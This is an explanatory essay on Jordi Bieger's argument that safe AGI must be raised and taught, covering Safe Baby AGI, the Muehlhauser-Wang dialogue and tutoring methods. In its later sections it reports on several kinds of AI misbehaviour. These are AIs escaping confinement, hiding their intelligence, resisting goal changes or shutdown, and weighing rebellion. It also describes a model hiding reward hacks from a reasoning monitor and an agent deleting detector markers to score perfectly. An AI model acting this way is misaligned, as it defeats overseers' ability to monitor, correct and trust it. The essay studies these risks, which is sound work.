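# Jordi Bieger on raising safe artificial general intelligence through teaching

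## Who Jordi Bieger is and the problem he took up

An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can learn a wide range of tasks, including ones its designers did not foresee. In the mid-2010s nobody had built one, and researchers did not agree on how to. Jordi Bieger, an AI researcher from the Netherlands, spent those years at Reykjavik University in Iceland working out how people might teach such a system. In the 2015 paper *Safe Baby AGI*, Bieger, his doctoral supervisor Kristinn R. Thórisson, and Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University in Philadelphia, argued that teaching is also the best hope of making it safe.

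Most machine learning of the period gave a teacher little to do. A year earlier, Bieger, Thórisson and Garrett had described the usual approach in *Raising AI*. Engineers choose a task, pick out the relevant variables and the rewards, and then leave the program to learn in the task or a simulation of it. If they want it to do something else, they start again by hand. Bieger and his co-authors point out that nobody raises children this way, by shutting them in a library and hoping they work out how to read.

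### Career and papers

Bieger earned bachelor's and master's degrees in artificial intelligence at Radboud University in Nijmegen. *A Survey of Stimulation Methods Used in SSVEP-Based BCIs* (Zhu, Bieger and colleagues, 2010), an early paper, reviewed the flickering lights and patterns used in one type of brain-computer interface. He moved to Iceland in spring 2013, according to *Artificial Pedagogy*, a notice from the Icelandic Institute for Intelligent Machines (IIIM). After a short job there, he began a doctorate that autumn at the Center for Analysis and Design of Intelligent Agents (CADIA). On 29 October 2015 he defended his thesis proposal on artificial pedagogy, his name for the systematic study of how to teach artificial learners. That year he also co-chaired the program committee of the AGI-15 conference and edited its proceedings with Ben Goertzel and Alexey Potapov.

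He later went to Delft University of Technology to work on Massive Open Online Deliberation (MOOD), a platform for structured public debate on moral questions. The latest record of his position is an undated edX biography, *Jordi Bieger*, which places him at Delft while a "final-year PhD candidate" at Reykjavik.

It is unclear whether he finished the doctorate. Reykjavík University's *PhD Thesis* page, which lists doctoral defences up to 2025, does not include him, but it also omits two graduates who appear on an older university list, so his absence proves little. His last publication in the computer science bibliography dblp, on the page *Jordi Bieger* (last updated in October 2024), is from 2019. The latest trace of him speaking about AI safety is a video on autonomy, superintelligence and consciousness, introduced on TU Delft's undated course page *2.0.5 Future considerations*.

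His main papers on AGI, drawn from dblp and from Thórisson's *Selected Publications & Presentations*, are these:

| Year | Paper | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | *Raising AI* | Bieger, Thórisson, Garrett |
| 2015 | *Safe Baby AGI* | Bieger, Thórisson, Wang |
| 2015 | *Towards Flexible Task Environments for Comprehensive Evaluation of Artificial Intelligent Systems and Automatic Learners* | Thórisson, Bieger, Schiffel, Garrett |
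| 2016 | *Why Artificial Intelligence Needs a Task Theory* | Thórisson, Bieger, Thorarensen, Sigurðardóttir, Steunebrink |
| 2016 | *Evaluation of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* | Bieger, Thórisson, Steunebrink, Thorarensen, Sigurðardóttir |
| 2016 | *FraMoTEC* | Thorarensen, Thórisson, Bieger, Sigurðardóttir |
| 2017 | *The Pedagogical Pentagon* | Bieger, Thórisson, Steunebrink |
| 2017 | *Evaluating Understanding* | Bieger, Thórisson |
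| 2017 | *A New AI Evaluation Cosmos* | Hernández-Orallo, Baroni, Bieger and six others |
| 2018 | *Task Analysis for Teaching Cumulative Learners* | Bieger, Thórisson |
| 2018 | *Requirements for General Intelligence* | Bieger, Thórisson |
| 2019 | *Cumulative Learning* | Thórisson, Bieger, Li, Wang |

The table leaves out *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers* (2016), which people often link with Bieger, because he did not write it. The paper is by Bas Steunebrink, Thórisson and Jürgen Schmidhuber. It is easy to mistake for Bieger's work because it directly follows the task theory paper in the proceedings of the 2016 AGI conference, and Thórisson and Steunebrink co-wrote both.

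### The problem in 2015

By 2015 the fear that machines would turn on people had moved from science fiction into academic work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had published *Superintelligence* the year before, and in January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, issued a list of research priorities for "robust and beneficial" AI.

Much of the alarm was about a fast takeoff, the hypothesis that an AI of roughly human ability would improve itself so quickly, within seconds, hours or days, that people would have no time to react. It would do so by acquiring more hardware, software, knowledge and skill. A system that can read and has internet access, for example, could take in a vast amount of knowledge, if its hardware and software could cope, and might then use that knowledge to acquire more hardware, software and skill. Growth would accelerate if each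 gain made the next one easier, and tail off if each made the next one harder. Bieger and colleagues note that researchers disagreed about which to expect, and that the answer depends on how the AGI works, which nobody knew.

A fast takeoff would be less frightening if the machine shared human values, but nothing guarantees that it would. Somebody would have to put those values in, and even one person's values are notoriously hard to spell out in enough detail for a program, let alone all of humanity's. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that capable AIs with very different goals would share intermediate aims, such as staying in operation and gathering resources. Bostrom developed this idea under the name instrumental convergence. Without human values, a powerful system with an ordinary goal might therefore have reason to act against people, because they compete with it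 for resources or could switch it off.

Anyone who accepts both arguments has a reason to delay work on AGI. Bieger and colleagues cite a January 2015 survey of responses to AGI risk by Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy for the suggestion that researchers should slow or stop this work while theorists try to guarantee that AGI will be safe. *Safe Baby AGI* opposes this proposal. The paper does not cover the danger of people deliberately misusing AGI, which is a large part of the subject.

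### Safety by specification

The advocates of waiting had in mind a guarantee that would be ready before the machine was. This specification-first approach aims to make an AI safe by fixing its goals, or proving properties of its design, before it runs.

Its simplest form is a hand-written utility function. The designer writes a rule *U* that gives every outcome a number, higher for better outcomes. For each action *a* open to it, the machine estimates the probability of each outcome *o* and works out the expected utility:

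EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × *U*(*o*), summed over all outcomes *o*

It then takes the action with the highest total. The designer has to put everything they want into *U*, in the right proportions, because the machine has no other source for it.

Bieger and colleagues illustrate the problem with a chess tutor who awards points for captured pieces to help a beginner along. They warn that if the points count for too much, the player may pass up a certain win to go on capturing. Suppose a win is worth 10 points and each captured pawn 1. A program that can give checkmate now would get 10 points. If it first takes three pawns and still has an 80% chance of winning, it can expect 3 + 0.8 × 10 = 11 points, so it delays the checkmate. The program is doing exactly what its designer specified. A chess tutor will notice and change the points. It would be harder to correct a function meant to cover everything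 people value, because nobody has a complete list to check it against, and there might not be time to correct a powerful machine.

The Gödel machine, which Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, adds proof to the specification. It is a design for a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the change is beneficial. The machine starts with some ordinary problem-solving code and a second piece of code that searches for proofs. The designer also gives it a set of axioms, which are formal statements about the hardware, the machine's own code, the environment and the utility function. The search is for theorems of one kind:

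expected utility of switching to the new code now > expected utility of keeping the old code and searching on

When the machine finds a proof of such a theorem, it switches to the new code. The right-hand side accounts for the chance that further searching could find a better rewrite, so the machine does not take the first small improvement if waiting is provably better. The new code may also replace the proof searcher.

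This is about as strong a guarantee as a self-modifying program could offer, but it is only as good as the axioms. If they describe the environment wrongly, a valid proof can recommend a harmful change. If the utility function overrates pawns, for example, the machine will adopt changes that make it better at collecting pawns. The machine also never makes a change whose benefit does not follow from the axioms, however well it would have worked. Schmidhuber later co-wrote *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers*, which proposes experience-based AI, a class of systems that improve themselves through small, reversible changes judged by experience.

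According to *Safe Baby AGI*, mathematics cannot guarantee the safety of a system that learns in an unpredictable world. The Gödel machine, which the paper does not mention, is the clearest example of what such a guarantee would look like.

### A machine that starts as a child

In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), Alan Turing suggested writing a program like a child's mind and educating it, instead of writing one to match an adult mind. This divides the work into two parts, the child program and its education. Bieger and colleagues think AGI is more likely to follow this "child AI" route than any other, largely because they think hand-coding all the knowledge of an adult, or even of a child, "borders on the impossible". They also think hand-coding it sounds undesirable for safety reasons. Their baby AGI is an AGI at the start of its operation, with little knowledge, few skills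 and few resources.

Their paper calls the two sides of Turing's division nature and nurture. A machine's nature is its design and starting state, and its nurture is everything that happens to it afterwards. Two copies of the same AGI would learn different things if they were raised in different places, and could then respond differently to the same situation. The source code therefore only partly determines the machine's behaviour. Bieger and colleagues thought that AGI research had concentrated on nature, and they wanted more attention to nurture.

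*Raising AI* supplies a second pair of terms. A system's realized intelligence is how much intelligence it shows at a given moment. Its potential intelligence is the most it could ever show in its lifetime. If *R*(*t*, *u*) stands for the realized intelligence of a system at time *t* after an upbringing *u*, then its potential is

*P* = the maximum of *R*(*t*, *u*) over all times *t* and all possible upbringings *u*

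A human baby has a high *P* and a very low *R*, and it soon dies if left alone. Bieger and colleagues predict from this distinction that if two systems have the same potential, the one that somebody raises should get further than the one left to itself. They also predict that a system may need less potential to reach a fixed level, such as that of a human adult, if it is raised well.

They leave the measure of intelligence unspecified, so for now nobody can compute *P* or *R*. *P* is the harder one to estimate, because a system has only one upbringing, and the result does not show how far a different upbringing would have taken it. This matters for safety as well as for teaching, because a baby AGI is harmless due to its low *R*, which is no evidence that its *P* is also low.

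The last idea is that any real AGI is resource-bounded: it has limited time, energy, hardware and knowledge, and can therefore make mistakes. More computing power does not remove the limit, because a system could draw endless conclusions from any body of knowledge and has time for only some of them. Even a system with all the right data may miss the conclusion it needs. Thórisson and his co-workers had been making this point for several years before *Safe Baby AGI*. In a paper on attention, their term for how a system allocates its limited resources, Helgi Páll Helgason, Eric Nivel and Thórisson complained that many AGI designs assumed infinite computing power and ignored the time limits on real tasks.

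One of the systems the group had in mind was AERA, the "auto-catalytic, endogenous, reflective architecture" built by Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues. AERA starts from a small amount of designer-written knowledge, called a seed, and builds models of itself and its surroundings as it gains experience. In one demonstration, an AERA agent watched two people hold a mock television interview about recycling and learned to take part in such a conversation, with a vocabulary of 100 words and no grammar supplied in advance.

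The Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS), which Wang presented in his 1995 doctoral thesis, is a program built on the assumption that its knowledge and resources will always be insufficient. It tracks how much evidence it has for and against each belief, can revise any belief, and gives the best answer it can find in the time available.

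## The argument that safe AGI must be raised

*Safe Baby AGI*, a four-page paper, argues that nobody can prove a learning system safe before it runs, so people will have to build some and study them. It holds that this should not be very dangerous, because an AGI starts out weak, grows in steps that people can watch, takes its values largely from its upbringing, and has little to gain from a rebellion. Each of these claims is open to a serious objection, and some look weaker now than in 2015.

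### Nobody can prove a learner safe from its design

Bieger and his co-authors describe an AGI as a "closed-loop learning controller". It acts, observes what happens, changes in response and acts again. In symbols, let *s* stand for everything the system knows and aims at, and *o* for what it observes next. A learning rule *L* and an action rule *A* then determine what it does:

next state = *L*(*s*, *o*), and action = *A*(*s*)

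The designer knows *L*, *A* and the starting state, but nobody knows the observations in advance, because they come from the world. After enough observations, *s* depends as much on the world as on the designer. A proof that the system always acts safely would have to cover every sequence of observations the world could supply, or assume that some never occur. Covering every sequence looks hopeless for a system that can learn almost anything, since some sequence will teach it something harmful. A proof that excludes some sequences guarantees safety only if those sequences never occur.

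Wang had made a fuller case three years earlier in an exchange of letters with Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that studied AGI safety. Muehlhauser (2012) published the exchange as *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue*. Wang first argues that a learner uses its beliefs to derive new goals from old ones, so its goals change with experience and need not follow logically from its original goals. Even if designers could keep the goals fixed, people disagree about what those goals should be. A system with goals that everyone liked could still cause harm through ignorance when it first encountered something unfamiliar. Wang concludes that claims about how a machine will behave in the world are empirical, so strong evidence can support them, but they can't be proved the way theorems can.

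Bieger and colleagues go too far when they call hard theoretical guarantees "impossible" for adaptive systems in unknown environments. Suppose a learning system controls a robot arm, and a short piece of fixed code between the two discards any command above a set speed. A programmer can prove that the code never lets a faster command through. The proof covers every sequence of observations because it does not depend on *s*. It requires only that the hardware works and that the learner cannot rewrite the code.

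The proof still does not make the arm safe, since a slow arm can knock a pan of boiling water off a stove. Wang told Muehlhauser that holding constant everything that determines a system's behaviour might give a guarantee, but would produce an ordinary computer with no intelligence. Engineers can prove things about a system's fixed parts, but most of the worry is about the part that learns.

Muehlhauser also pointed out that plenty of safety work can be done without an AGI to study, such as finding out what people actually want. Bieger and colleagues write that any proposal about the safety of AGIs rests on "weak conjecture" until real ones exist, which seems unfair to this kind of work.

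Wang acknowledged that education can't guarantee safety any more than design can. He expected controlling an AGI's experience to be the main way to make it safe, but he thought controlling all of it was practically impossible. One reader of the dialogue objected that people are bad at raising children and that a machine would be far less predictable than a child, so trying to build one "sounds deeply irresponsible". In the reader's view, Wang had explained why safety research might fail but had given no reason to keep funding AGI. The first premise does not address this objection, so the reply has to be that mistakes with an early AGI would do little harm.

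### An AGI starts out nearly harmless

A new AGI has only the hardware and data that people have given it, so its keepers can decide what it gets next. Bieger and colleagues write that to prevent a fast takeoff, the keepers must withhold whatever could set off explosive growth, such as the combination of reading and internet access. Other researchers had already proposed ways to do this, including confinement, virtual worlds, resets and monitoring. The usual objection to confinement is that a very intelligent AGI would charm its keepers into releasing it, or hide how intelligent it was. *Safe Baby AGI* argues that a baby AGI could do neither.

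Developers of language models have used the opposite order. They first train a model to predict text, on an enormous amount of it, and only afterwards train it to behave in particular ways. Before that second stage starts, the model has learned much of what people have written about fraud, hacking and war. Developers then give many models internet access.

A language model is harmless at the very start of its training, when it produces gibberish, but this does not support the premise, because nobody can teach it how to behave before it can follow a lesson. By the time it can, it is no longer the harmless baby the argument requires.

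A better defence is that knowing about something differs from being able to do it. A model that has learned about hacking from books can do little harm without tools or an outside connection, and its developers still choose when to provide them. But then these restrictions keep it harmless, rather than its ignorance. The reply about the guards is also weaker, since a model can learn persuasion from text.

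Bieger and colleagues had in mind systems like AERA and NARS, which start with very little, but they wrote more broadly that any practical AGI will "unavoidably" start in a baby-like state. The most capable AI systems of 2026 reached the stage where people could teach them conduct without going through that state, though AGI might still come from a different kind of system.

### People can see danger coming and stop it

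Bieger and colleagues point out that even the most grandiose predictions do not have an AI going from harmless to threatening humanity in a single step. They think it should be easy to notice that a young system is radically improving itself, gathering resources or learning about warfare. Its keepers should let it develop only as far as they are comfortable with, and use what they observe to make it better and safer.

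A step in a system's growth is an opportunity to intervene only if it lasts long enough for someone to act. In the fastest takeoff scenarios, a dozen steps might happen in one afternoon, and the only protection would be to have withheld the hardware and knowledge beforehand. Even if growth is slow, observers will at some point be unable to trust what they see, because a baby AGI cannot hide anything but a more capable system might. Nobody knows where that point is, and a system past it could look exactly like one that has not reached it.

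The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading AI models before release, has been tracking how well people can monitor them. A common method is to have one AI read another's actions, its written reasoning or both, and to block harmful actions before they take effect. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties this monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) adds that developers cannot yet guarantee that agents will behave as intended, and that in recent incidents, including one during AISI's own testing, they did not.

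This is bad news for a plan that depends on spotting trouble early. It is also, to a small extent, an example of the plan working, because AI has grown over several generations of models and testers measured the decline while monitors were still of some use. The premise was right that there would be steps, but it was too much to assume that the later ones would be as easy to see as the early ones.

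It is unclear whether anyone would stop. *Safe Baby AGI* does not say who decides that a system has gone far enough, or what happens if a competing laboratory is comfortable with going further. Bieger and colleagues compare AGI with nuclear energy, biological agents and genetic engineering, and ask for the same caution and care. Muehlhauser had instead used biology to challenge Wang's claim that greater safety could only come from more research on all related topics. He asked whether people should then work on making Ron Fouchier's altered H5N1 bird flu virus even deadlier. Wang did not address the example, but answered that nobody had the evidence to ask others to slow their research down.

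### Upbringing shapes values

Bieger and colleagues spend about half a page on the teaching itself. They suggest that teachers emphasize peaceful ways of reaching goals, since an AI is unlikely to consider using skills it has never learned. Teachers could also explain the risks of aggression and the value of relationships, lead the system through stages of moral development, and teach it directly what to value. They base this on Wang's view that an AGI's starting goals will not always dominate its later decisions.

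Muehlhauser accepted that a learner's intermediate goals would change, but he denied that its final goals would. An agent is more likely to achieve a final goal if it keeps that goal, so it has a reason to resist any change to it. Wang ended the exchange there, saying that they had made their different beliefs clear. The best reply is probably that a beginner can't yet resist such a change, because it doesn't understand that somebody is changing its goals and has no means of preventing it. Later, the same tendency would help a good teacher, because a well-raised system would protect what it had learned, but a system would protect bad lessons just as firmly.

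Other readers criticised the comparison with children. One, commenting on the dialogue Muehlhauser published, thought it would take a tremendous amount of evidence to show that a machine built from scratch can be made safe in the same way as a human child, and that Wang had offered none. Someone replied that a childlike start is obvious for researchers who copy the brain's algorithms. Others disagreed about how well upbringing works even on people. One wrote that children mostly grow up to be average and rarely become Genghis Khan, and another asked how dangerous an average person would be with superhuman power. In Wang's favour, developers can control an AGI's upbringing to a degree that no parent can.

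Wang needs only the claim that experience shapes goals, not the stronger claim that an AGI closely resembles a child. He told Muehlhauser that an AGI would differ from people in its body, initial motivation and experience. But a parent can count on a child having roughly the same drives as other people, which is partly why familiar methods of upbringing have fairly predictable results. A teacher who can't count on this may know that a lesson will change an AGI without knowing how.

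Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a case of this. In a small training run, separate from any production model, a penalty for reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task properly) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent over the course of training, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

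In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, so the penalty is the likely cause. A teacher who judged the model by what it wrote would have thought the lesson was working.

Teaching has had better results elsewhere. In 2025 Bronson Schoen and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about written principles against covert action before it acted. In their tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. The trained model also recognized more often that it was being tested, which can improve a model's behaviour, so part of the gain may not carry over to real use.

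Nobody can yet predict reliably which of these outcomes a given lesson will have. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) says that qualitative arguments still dominate the discussion of why training makes some traits more common, and it proposes a way to measure the pressures involved. Upbringing clearly shapes conduct, but the argument for raising AGI also requires that teachers can tell what they have taught.

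### A fallible AI would find rebellion risky

The last premise is a reply to the instrumental convergence argument. Bieger and colleagues grant that an all-knowing AI might immediately see that people were a threat, but argue that it would also see a million other ways to avoid that threat. An AI with limited resources and many conflicting goals might never consider whether people were a threat, or might come to regard them as valuable partners. They cite Mark Waser, who thought that Omohundro's list of basic AI drives left out the most important one, a drive towards cooperation and community.

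If the AI did consider rebelling, it would know that it makes mistakes and that a failed attempt could get it destroyed. Even researching rebellion might reveal its intentions. It would have to prepare in secret, and it could not rule out that a stronger AI was doing the same.

A little arithmetic shows when this would deter it. Let *W* be the value to the system of a successful rebellion, *F* the value of a failed one and *C* the value of continuing to cooperate. If *p* is its chance of success, rebellion has the higher expected value only when

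*p* > (*C* − *F*) / (*W* − *F*)

With *W* = 100, *F* = 0 and *C* = 60, the system would need more than a 60% chance of success, which no beginner has. But *p* rises as the system grows, and the threshold falls if cooperation becomes less attractive. A system that expects people to shut it down might put *C* at 10, and would then need only more than a 10% chance. Fallibility doesn't always lead to caution either, because a fallible system can overestimate its own chances.

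Muehlhauser made the related point that the more knowledge and resources a system has, the more confident people can be that it will achieve its final goals, whatever those are. He wrote that a superintelligent machine whose only goal was to finish *Super Mario Bros* within 30 minutes would very probably do so. Being easily distracted or mistaken therefore offers less and less protection as the system grows. On this premise, the teacher has some time at the beginning, when a badly taught system would still have good reasons to behave.

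All of this concerns an AI that turns on its makers and leaves out human misuse. The omission is especially awkward for these authors because Wang told Muehlhauser that an AGI's design is "morally neutral", so different experience can produce very different goals. If so, a criminal or a hostile government could raise a harmful AGI from the same design, and better teaching methods would make this easier.

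### Experience-based AI

*Safe Baby AGI* says little about what kind of machine would be safe to raise. Steunebrink, Thórisson and Schmidhuber (2016) proposed one kind, experience-based AI (expai), in *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers*. They were sceptical of proof-based designs like the Gödel machine, because people lack the wisdom to write a flawless utility function, and a system with a flawed one might perfect itself in the wrong direction.

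An expai system grows from a small seed and makes changes without proving anything about them. Steunebrink (2017), in *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, lists five properties that each change should have. Imagine a household robot that keeps dropping wet cups:

- **Fine-grained:** it changes something small, such as its grip on wet cups.
- **Additive:** it adds the new grip and keeps the old one.
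- **Tentative:** it relies on the new grip only a little at first.
- **Rated over time:** the grip's rating goes up or down with each cup it holds or drops.
- **Revertible:** if the rating stays low, the robot goes back to the old grip.

Reverting a change does not mend a cup that has already been broken, so trial and error is suitable only for mistakes that people can tolerate. To prevent other mistakes, the designers build in drives that the system cannot delete. They admit that it might still get around a drive, for example by operating on its own hardware, so they also want to test whether it understands its constraints and has come to value them. Some of these tests would put it in situations where the constraints are hard to keep. Steunebrink adds that the system's values have to settle before it is able to stop someone from switching it off.

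Self-improvement by trial and error has since become practical. Jenny Zhang and colleagues presented the Darwin Gödel Machine in 2025. In it, a coding agent rewrites its own code, and the program tests each new version on programming problems and keeps an archive of versions to build on. The agent's score on one benchmark rose from 20% to 50%. Schmidhuber co-wrote a successor that year, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which chooses versions to develop by how well their descendants perform.

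Both rely on trials instead of proofs, and an archive makes it easy to return to an earlier version. But they can rewrite large parts of an agent at once, and they rate it by benchmark scores instead of a lifetime of experience. Neither has a teacher or a set of values to learn. Zhang and colleagues also ran into the problem of the flawed utility function. They scored agents on avoiding made-up results from tools the agents had not used, and one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the detector relied on.

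## How to teach an artificial learner

Bieger's other papers cover teaching in more detail than *Safe Baby AGI*. They deal mainly with teaching skills, or how to get a system to do a task at all, but teaching values would require many of the same methods.

### Nine ways to tutor

In *Raising AI*, Bieger and colleagues use "tutoring" to mean help with learning a new task. They list nine kinds, most of them familiar from the way people and other animals bring up their young. A tennis coach could use them all:

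| Method | In a tennis lesson | What the learner needs |
|---|---|---|
| Heuristic rewarding: extra feedback along the way | Praise every ball that clears the net, even if the player loses the point | A mechanism that treats some inputs as rewards |
| Decomposition: teaching parts of the task separately | Practise only the serve | The ability to keep old skills while learning new ones |
| Simplification: starting with an easy version | Use a small court and slow balls | The ability to carry over what it learned to harder versions |
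| Situation selection: choosing what the learner faces | Keep hitting to a weak backhand | Little extra, but the tutor must be able to find the weak spots |
| Teleoperation: controlling the learner's actions | Stand behind the player and move their arm | A body or controls that the tutor can operate, and the ability to learn from moves it did not choose |
| Demonstration: doing the task in front of the learner | Serve while the player watches | The ability to recognize the tutor's actions and match them to its own |
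| Coaching: giving instructions during the task | Shout "move back!" in the middle of a rally | A shared language, and a link from words to actions |
| Explanation: giving information or advice in advance | Compare a serve to throwing a ball | Language, memory, and knowledge to connect the new idea to |
| Cooperation: doing the task together | Play doubles with the learner | Whatever the other methods involved require |

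Decomposition and simplification both give the learner something easier to start with, but a learner is more likely to manage the full task straight after simplification. Someone who has played only on a small court can probably get through a match on a full-sized one, but someone who has practised only the serve can't.

Explanation demands more of a learner than any other teaching method. A baby AGI, with little language and almost no knowledge, could not follow the moral explanations that *Safe Baby AGI* recommends. Its first lessons in conduct would have to rely on simpler methods, such as rewards.

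### Why a simple learner needs help

Bieger and colleagues illustrate the methods with tabular Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The program keeps a table with a number, *Q*, for every action in every situation. *Q* estimates how much reward will follow from the action, and rewards that come later count for less. After each action, the program updates the number:

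new *Q* = old *Q* + 0.05 × (reward + 0.75 × best *Q* in the next situation − old *Q*)

The 0.05 is the learning rate, which sets how far one experience can move the estimate. The 0.75 is the discount factor, which reduces the value of a reward for each step of delay. Every *Q* starts at 0, and reaching the goal gives a reward of 100. The program usually takes the action with the highest *Q* but sometimes picks one at random to keep exploring.

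Without help, the program wanders until it reaches the goal by luck. This first success raises the value of the last move to 0.05 × 100 = 5 and changes no other value. If the program reaches the goal again by the same route, the value of the second-to-last move rises to 0.05 × 0.75 × 5 = 0.1875. The value of the move before that stays at zero until the third success, when it rises to about 0.007. The program therefore learns the route backwards from the goal, one move per success, and the values of the earlier moves are very small at first.

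The program had three tasks: finding its way across a 15×15 grid, solving a 3×2 sliding puzzle, and a compound task of solving the puzzle and crossing a 5×5 grid, one after the other. The measure was how many training steps it needed to behave optimally.

In heuristic rewarding, the tutor took away 1 point for each bad move. This lowers the move's value to −0.05, below the 0 of untried moves, so the program can learn to avoid it long before finding the goal. In simplification, the tutor started the program close to the goal or on a small grid, and made the task harder each time the program mastered the current level. In situation selection, the tutor trained the program on the positions where it still made mistakes, one after another. In teleoperation, the tutor forced the program to make the right moves.

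The tutor used demonstration only on the large grid. It went to the program's square and then took a step towards the goal, while two extra inputs gave the program its distance from the tutor. On the puzzle, the tutor coached the program through an extra input that gave the correct move, but the program still had to learn what each instruction meant.

Decomposition was used for the compound task, which combined a 3×2 puzzle with a 5×5 grid. The player can reach 360 arrangements of the puzzle, and the grid has 25 squares, so there are 9,000 combinations to learn about. The two parts have only 385 situations in total when learned separately.

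Bieger and colleagues did not include examples of explanation or cooperation. They could have imitated explanation by filling in the table with nearly correct numbers, but that would have skipped the hard part, which is working out what an explanation means. They left out cooperation because it was too broad and the other examples already covered some of it.

Every improvement they plotted was statistically significant (*p* < 0.0001), but they plotted only positive results. They write that this is "not an experimental study" and that the results do not show that any method is generally better than another, or that it always helps. The results do show that seven of the nine methods can help a very simple learner in at least one task, but not how often the same methods would make no difference or do harm.

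### How tutoring goes wrong

Bieger and colleagues say that leaving the learner alone sometimes works better than tutoring it. A tutored learner may pursue a proxy reward rather than the real goal, like a chess player who keeps capturing pieces instead of trying to win. It may also fail to recombine parts of a task that it was taught separately.

Suppose the tutor teaches the puzzle first and gives 100 points for solving it. The program learns that the last move is worth 100. In the compound task, that move only takes it to the start of the grid. If the goal is ten moves away, the correct value is 100 × 0.75¹⁰, or about 5.6. The program has a table full of values that are much too high, and it has to unlearn them.

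Even teleoperation can fail with this kind of learner. Forcing the right move updates only that move's value and leaves the alternatives at their starting values. This is fine if they start at 0. But if they start at 50, the program will prefer moves it has never tried to the right move four steps from the goal, which has a correct value of about 42.

Tutoring also takes the tutor's time. A program in a simulation may take thousands of steps per second, and no person can keep up. If it needs a million steps to learn a task alone, at 1,000 steps per second, it will finish in about 17 minutes. If a tutor cuts this to 10,000 steps but needs two seconds for each one, the lesson takes more than five and a half hours.

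Bieger and colleagues suggest using specialized AI programs as tutors, and mention one that learned when to make moves for its student in several video games. They expect that AGIs may eventually raise other AGIs. That would solve the problem of speed. But *Safe Baby AGI* relies on people watching the system grow up, and those people would then have to trust the tutor as well.

### The Pedagogical Pentagon

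In his thesis proposal, as summarized by IIIM, Bieger planned to develop a theory of which teaching methods suit which learners and tasks, and a way to evaluate both learners and teachers. *The Pedagogical Pentagon* (2017), by Bieger, Thórisson and Steunebrink, divides the subject into five parts: learners, task-environments (tasks together with their surroundings), testing, training and teaching.

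Learners and task-environments come first because people can study much about each without studying the other, training or testing. Training means putting a learner in a task-environment to change what it knows, and testing means observing it in one to find out what it knows, so a theory of either has to draw on theories of learners and tasks. Teaching needs all four, since a teacher tests the learner, uses the result to choose what to train next, and tests again.

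The parts also limit one another. The task restricts which learners can do it, and the learner restricts which methods will work. For example, explaining something by analogy won't help a system that can't reason by analogy. If the teacher insists on a method, someone must find or build a learner that can use it. A teacher who is short of time may have to use the same exercise for training and testing, and a hint that helps the learner can then spoil the test.

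Bieger and colleagues count a learner's priorities as part of its knowledge, along with its beliefs and skills, so a teacher may aim to change what the learner wants. This would include teaching it values. They warn that a learner may do poorly on a test because it lacks the skill, misunderstood the instructions, or does not care about doing well. It may also do well because it has learned only to pass tests.

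Bieger and his colleagues want a theory that predicts both what a teacher will do and what the teacher should do. Their example is a chess teacher who doesn't know that a pupil is deaf. The teacher will probably start by talking, notice that it isn't working, and try something else, though it would have been better to start with that other method.

The Pentagon can't make such predictions for an artificial learner because it has no measurements or formulas. For now, it is useful mainly as a checklist of what a teacher has to find out. Bieger and his coauthors call a full theory "(vastly) beyond the scope" of the paper. They can't simply borrow one from human education, because most theories of how people learn rest on assumptions that don't hold for machines. But they expect one idea to carry over, Lev Vygotsky's zone of proximal development, which is the range of tasks just beyond what a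 learner can already do, where it learns most.

### A curriculum for landing aircraft

Bieger used air traffic control as a real job to plan a curriculum for. In *A Task Analysis for Automating Arrival Control*, part of a project partly funded by Isavia, Iceland's aviation authority, Bieger and Thórisson (2018) looked for work that a system could learn in stages and gradually take over from human controllers. This requires cumulative learning, a form of continual learning in which new knowledge builds on old knowledge without erasing it.

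They gave four jobs marks out of 10 for how well each suited the project. Arrival control, which means spacing landing aircraft, got 8.5. Keeping aircraft apart in the rest of the airspace got 8, managing controllers' workload 4, and helping controllers follow new directives 2. The project was about dividing tasks into parts, yet arrival control got only 5 for how well it could be divided, against 7 for the runner-up. Its advantage was that they could start with a very simple version and gradually make it harder.

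In this version, there is a fixed number of aircraft, each with a known speed and distance from the runway. The system can tell an aircraft to speed up or slow down by 10%, and the change is instant. It gets 10 points when an aircraft lands and loses 1,000 if another lands within a minute of it. It has three things to learn:

1. **Predict arrival times.** Divide each aircraft's distance by its speed.
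2. **Detect conflicts.** Check whether two aircraft will land too close together.
3. **Resolve conflicts.** Try speeding up the first aircraft of the pair. If this creates a conflict with the aircraft ahead, try slowing down the second. If this creates a conflict with the aircraft behind, slow it down anyway.

Suppose four aircraft, A to D, are approaching. B is 100 km away and C is 105 km away, both flying at 600 km/h. The landing times, in minutes from now, are:

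| Aircraft | No change | Speed up B | Slow down C instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| B | 10.0 | 9.1 | 10.0 |
| C | 10.5 | 10.5 | 11.7 |
| D | 14.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |

B and C are only half a minute apart, so they conflict. Speeding up B to 660 km/h separates it from C but brings it too close to A. The system therefore keeps B at its current speed and slows C to 540 km/h, which puts C well behind B and still clear of D.

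Bieger and Thórisson acknowledge that their approach is overkill for this task, which a programmer could code in a few lines. The simple version lets them try out teaching methods before they add weather, data errors, and commands that pilots reject. They planned to test three of the nine methods: heuristic rewarding, simplification, and decomposition.

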